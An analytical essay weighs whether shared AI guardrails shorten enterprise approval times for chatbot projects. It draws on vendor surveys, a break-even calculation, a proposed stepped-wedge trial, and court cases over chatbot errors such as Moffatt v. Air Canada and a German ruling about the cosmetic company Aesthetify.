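Suppose a bank has ten chatbot projects, and each team has to convince the security department that its chatbot won't reveal account numbers. If the teams share a guardrail, the department can test that filter thoroughly once and then check that each team has connected it properly, instead of examining ten different solutions.

McKinsey, a consultancy that sells guardrails through its Iguazio platform, recommends building them from components that a company can reconfigure for different uses. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, are more critical of guardrails but agree that they appeal to engineers because one set of filters can serve many products and a team can update the filters without retraining the main model.

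Much of the time guardrails could save is waiting time, since a two-hour review may sit in a queue for three weeks. Zapier's *The ultimate enterprise AI governance report*, from a company that sells workflow automation, asked 100 managers and senior technical staff what caused the most day-to-day friction in governing AI. The most common answer, at 36%, was waiting for reviews, approvals or escalations.

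A guardrail shortens that wait only if reviewers then do less. If the legal team examines every project as closely as before, it now has to examine the guardrail too. Reviewers also have a good reason to retest a shared guardrail in each new setting, because in Liu's tests one prompt injection detector caught 95% of attacks on one benchmark and 2% on another.

Something other than approval may be delaying a project. In a survey by OutSystems, which sells software development tools, 38% of respondents named older computer systems as the main reason projects stall between pilot and production, according to AI News. If connecting a chatbot to those systems takes 12 weeks and approval happens at the same time, cutting approval from six weeks to two doesn't change the launch date.

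### The work a guardrail adds

Someone has to turn the company's rules into a policy that a guardrail can apply. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) tested whether language models could do this from internal documents for two applications, one in human resources and one in a security operations center. Security engineers wrote reference policies for comparison. On the security application, every requirement Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted was genuine, but the model misclassified so many of them that its overall score was very low. Newer models would probably do better, but a company would still need someone to check their work.

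Guardrails still need work after launch. *SafeGPT* (2026), a proposed guardrail system for businesses, uses reports of false positives to adjust thresholds and reports of misses to update the classifiers, with periodic retraining. When the system can't repair an answer automatically, a person reviews it. A company also has to repeat its tests whenever the main model changes, because a new model may word its answers differently or fail in new ways.

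Whether all this saves time depends heavily on the number of projects:

net hours saved = n × (s − a) − F

Here n is the number of projects in a year, s is the review time saved on each, a is the time needed to connect and test the guardrail on each, and F is the time spent on work that doesn't depend on the number of projects. Suppose s is 40 hours and a is 10. The company spends 400 hours writing policies and setting thresholds, 100 hours retesting after each of four model changes, and 260 hours on false alarms, so F is 1,060. Over the year, the guardrail adds a net 910 hours of work with 5 projects and saves a net 1,940 hours with 100. The company needs 36 projects to break even in the first year, and 22 in the second if the policies need no rewriting.

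These hours are invented, and real figures are hard to find. In Zapier's survey, 59% of leaders said their companies spent at least $1 million a year on AI governance, including staff, outside services and software. TDAN's *AI Governance Reaches an Inflection Point* cites a survey by OneTrust, another seller of governance software, in which time spent managing AI risk had risen 37% in a year. Both figures cover far more than guardrails. A guardrail could also make launches earlier but increase the total work, if it replaced a long wait for a lawyer with several days of an engineer's time.

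### "12x more AI projects"

Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports that companies using AI governance tools put "over 12x more AI projects into production". Databricks, a data and AI software company, based its analysis on how more than 20,000 customers used its platform, mostly between November 2024 and October 2025, rather than on a survey. It calls governance "the precondition" for deploying AI agents at scale, and it sells a governance product, AI Gateway, that includes guardrails.

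The number is a count of projects, so it doesn't measure how long any of them took. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the result as a correlation and the comparison group as "the average firm". The article also notes that the data can't be statistically projected to businesses in general, but Craig Wiley, a product director at Databricks, argued that they should still be broadly meaningful because the customer base is so large.

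A large sample doesn't correct for differences that already existed between the two groups. Company size may be one such difference. In Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey*, 19% of respondents from companies with more than 5,000 employees had several generative AI systems in production, and 62% had a role or office for AI governance. At companies with 500 employees or fewer, the figures were 4% and 36%. Large companies therefore tend to have more of both, whether or not one causes the other.

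Differences like these can produce a ratio as large as Databricks' even if governance tools have no effect at all. Take 1,000 invented customers:

| | Customers | Share using governance tools | Projects in production, each |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Large and experienced | 100 | 85% | 50 |
| All others | 900 | 5% | 2 |

Within each row, customers with the tools have the same number of projects as customers without them. Overall, the 130 customers with the tools average 33.4 projects, about 12 times the average of 2.8 for the other 870.

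Companies may also buy guardrails because they already have many projects. If a guardrail pays for itself only above 36 projects, companies will tend to buy one once they pass that number. Databricks could test these explanations by comparing customers of the same size that had the same number of projects before one of them adopted the tools, but it reports no such comparison.

Comparing each company before and after it installed a guardrail would not be enough to show whether the guardrail sped deployment, because companies are moving more AI projects into production anyway. Of the more than 3,200 business and IT leaders surveyed for Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise*, 25% said their organization had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production, and 54% expected to reach that level within three to six months. A company that installed a guardrail during those months would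 probably have launched more projects than before even without it.

### Surveys of value, friction and hopes

Gartner, a research and advisory firm, surveyed 360 people at organizations with at least 250 employees in May and June 2025. According to its *Regular AI System Assessments Triple the Likelihood of High GenAI Value* (2025), organizations that bought AI governance products from outside vendors were 1.9 times as likely to report higher value from generative AI. Organizations with AI governance platforms were also 3.4 times as likely to achieve highly effective AI governance, according to Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026). Neither result concerns speed, and companies' experience with AI could explain both. In Gartner's *45% of Organizations With High AI Maturity Keep AI Projects Operational* (2025), almost 60% of leaders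 at the most AI-mature organizations had centralized their AI strategy, governance, data and infrastructure, so good governance tends to come with other advantages.

Zapier's survey addresses the question more directly. The research firm NewtonX ran it in early 2026 with 100 leaders and 100 practitioners at companies with more than 1,000 employees in the United States, Canada and Europe. Of the leaders, 99% said governance or risk reviews delayed AI projects at least sometimes, and 96% agreed that building governance into tools helps teams move faster with confidence. Of the practitioners, 94% agreed that companies should enforce future governance mainly through systems and guardrails instead of manual reviews.

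But when the survey asked leaders what had helped them scale AI securely so far, only 9% chose policy enforcement built into tools, the lowest share for any option. With 100 leaders surveyed, the true figure could plausibly be from 4% to 16%. Zapier attributes the low share to few companies having built such controls yet, which may well be right. Practitioners ranked these controls second among the things that had helped. The near-unanimous answers reflect what people expect from guardrails, and nobody reported how many days a guardrail had saved.

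*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of security staff who use language models, found that nearly all participants recommended having the model draw on retrieved documents to reduce errors, but only one reported doing it.

Gradient Flow's survey, by contrast, suggests that governance doesn't clearly speed up launches. Pacific AI sponsored the survey, which ran from February to May 2025 and had 351 respondents, recruited mainly through newsletters, partners and advertising. Asked what held AI governance back, 45% of respondents, and 56% of technical leaders, cited pressure to get products to market quickly. If governance clearly sped up launches, this pressure would be a reason to do more of it. However, governance could still delay a company's first project and speed up later ones. The survey also counts training and audits as governance, along with automated checks.

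ModelOp, which sells AI governance software, surveyed 100 senior AI, data and technology leaders for its *2026 AI Governance Benchmark Report*. It reports that projects are reaching the market faster, but links the improvement to ready-made AI components from vendors. Those might include guardrails, but they also include models and agents.

Case reports are no more precise. McKinsey cites the bank ING, which designed a customer service chatbot with guardrails from the start to filter out sensitive information and risky advice. McKinsey gives no launch time, with or without the guardrails. It concedes that its recommended steps might seem to slow a company down, but says they help the company manage or avert crises, which is a claim about safety, not speed.

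### An experiment that would settle it

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng and Balayn, 2026) reviews 161 studies of how people in industry try to develop AI responsibly. The studies' methods include interviews, surveys, workshops and ethnographies (close observation of people at work). These methods can explain why an approval stalls, but it takes an experiment to establish how much sooner the approval would have come with a guardrail.

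A company that plans to give every team the same guardrail could introduce it in random order. For example, it could draw lots among 40 teams and add ten every two months. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. At each stage, the teams still waiting provide a comparison.

Say that average approval time falls from 40 days to 24 for the first ten teams. Over the same period it falls from 40 to 32 for the teams still waiting, because reviewers are getting used to AI projects. The estimated effect is:

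(24 − 40) − (32 − 40) = −8 days

A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the guardrail with 16.

The company would have to measure time from when a team proposes a project, because the team may spend weeks setting up the guardrail before it asks for approval. It would also have to count rejected and abandoned projects, or a process that got rid of every difficult project would look fast. And it should record the hours engineers and reviewers spend, any incidents, and any products it has to withdraw or restore to an earlier version after launch.

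This design can understate the guardrail's benefit when teams share reviewers. If the guardrail frees up the legal team's time, the waiting teams' projects will move faster too. Randomizing whole divisions that have their own reviewers would avoid this.

It's also important to separate the effect of the guardrail from that of the lighter review that comes with it, because a company could shorten its reviews without a guardrail. The company could give some teams a shorter review and no guardrail, at least for low-risk internal tools, to find out whether the guardrail made the shorter review safe or was merely an excuse for it.

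Effects on speed are much easier to detect than effects on safety. If approval times have a standard deviation of 20 days, a simple comparison needs about 63 projects per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-day difference. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling of incidents, from 5% of projects to 10%, requires about 435 per group. Projects from the same team tend to resemble each other, so the real numbers would be higher. Few companies have that many projects, so several would have to pool their results.

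Even a clear drop in approval time might not be an improvement. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (2026) argues that effective governance must be able to delay deployment when necessary. Outside experts could check whether the faster process was simply letting bad projects through by judging a sample of its decisions alongside those of teams without the guardrail, without knowing which were which.

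### Approved, filtered and still liable

Burt and colleagues have a more basic objection to replacing legal review with a guardrail. Guardrails catch categories of content defined in advance, such as threats or hate speech, while legal risk usually depends on context. Financial advice, for example, can be misleading without containing any offensive words. All three authors work at Luminos.AI, which benefits commercially if companies want more than guardrails. They also understate what some guardrails can do, since a grounding check compares an answer with a company's documents. But courts have already dealt with cases like those they describe.

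In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets to and from Toronto and applied. The airline refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, excluded completed trips.

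In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it couldn't be held liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

A filter for harmful content would have passed the chatbot's answer because it was polite and relevant, even though it was wrong. A grounding check might have caught the error by comparing the answer with the linked page. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Given the date, it may have been an older scripted system, so the case is better evidence about liability than about generative AI.

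A German case from May 2026 involved a guardrail added after launch. A chatbot for the cosmetic treatment company Aesthetify falsely told a user that its two managing directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. After a consumer group complained, the company told the chatbot to answer questions about specialists neutrally and added a keyword filter that suppressed "Facharzt", the German word for a medical specialist. According to the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the ease of the fix as proof that the company controlled its chatbot, and added that the company could reasonably have made the change before launch.

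The filter worked, but only after someone had discovered which word to block. It would also suppress true statements, because Aesthetify had advertised that other doctors on its staff, some of whom have since left, did hold specialist titles. In *Liability for AI* (2026), the lawyer Marian Klingebiel also concludes from the case that training a chatbot only on accurate information doesn't protect the company. The court allowed an appeal, so the ruling may not be final.

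Some mistakes would get past a grounding check too. The Drive reports that a Canadian BMW dealer's chatbot offered a customer C$27,162.79 for a used car, having confused what the customer owed with what the dealer would pay. The dealer honored the offer after a broadcaster called. A check that searched the dealer's records for the number might well have found it.

How much a guardrail helps in court depends on the law. In Hamm, the company was held responsible for the false statements as its own statements, so a guardrail would have helped only by preventing them. The same month, a Munich court similarly held a search engine operator responsible for false statements about companies in its AI-generated summaries (LG München I, 2026). But in China, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim in January 2026 against the developer of a chatbot that had invented a university campus. Sixth Tone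 reports that users there must prove both fault and actual harm. Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, writes that filters, clear warnings and other reasonable safeguards have helped Chinese providers defend such claims.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no comparable US decision as of June. A California law bars companies from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still present evidence on whether the harm was foreseeable. Records of guardrail tests could help a company on that question, or hurt it if they show that the company knew about a gap.

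A legal team that approves a chatbot because it has a toxicity filter may therefore save time by skipping the issues most likely to lead to a legal claim, such as whether the chatbot states prices and refund rules correctly. Klingebiel recommends combining guardrails with human review, continuous monitoring and spot checks. Spot checks after launch need not delay deployment, but human review brings back some of the work the guardrail was supposed to replace.
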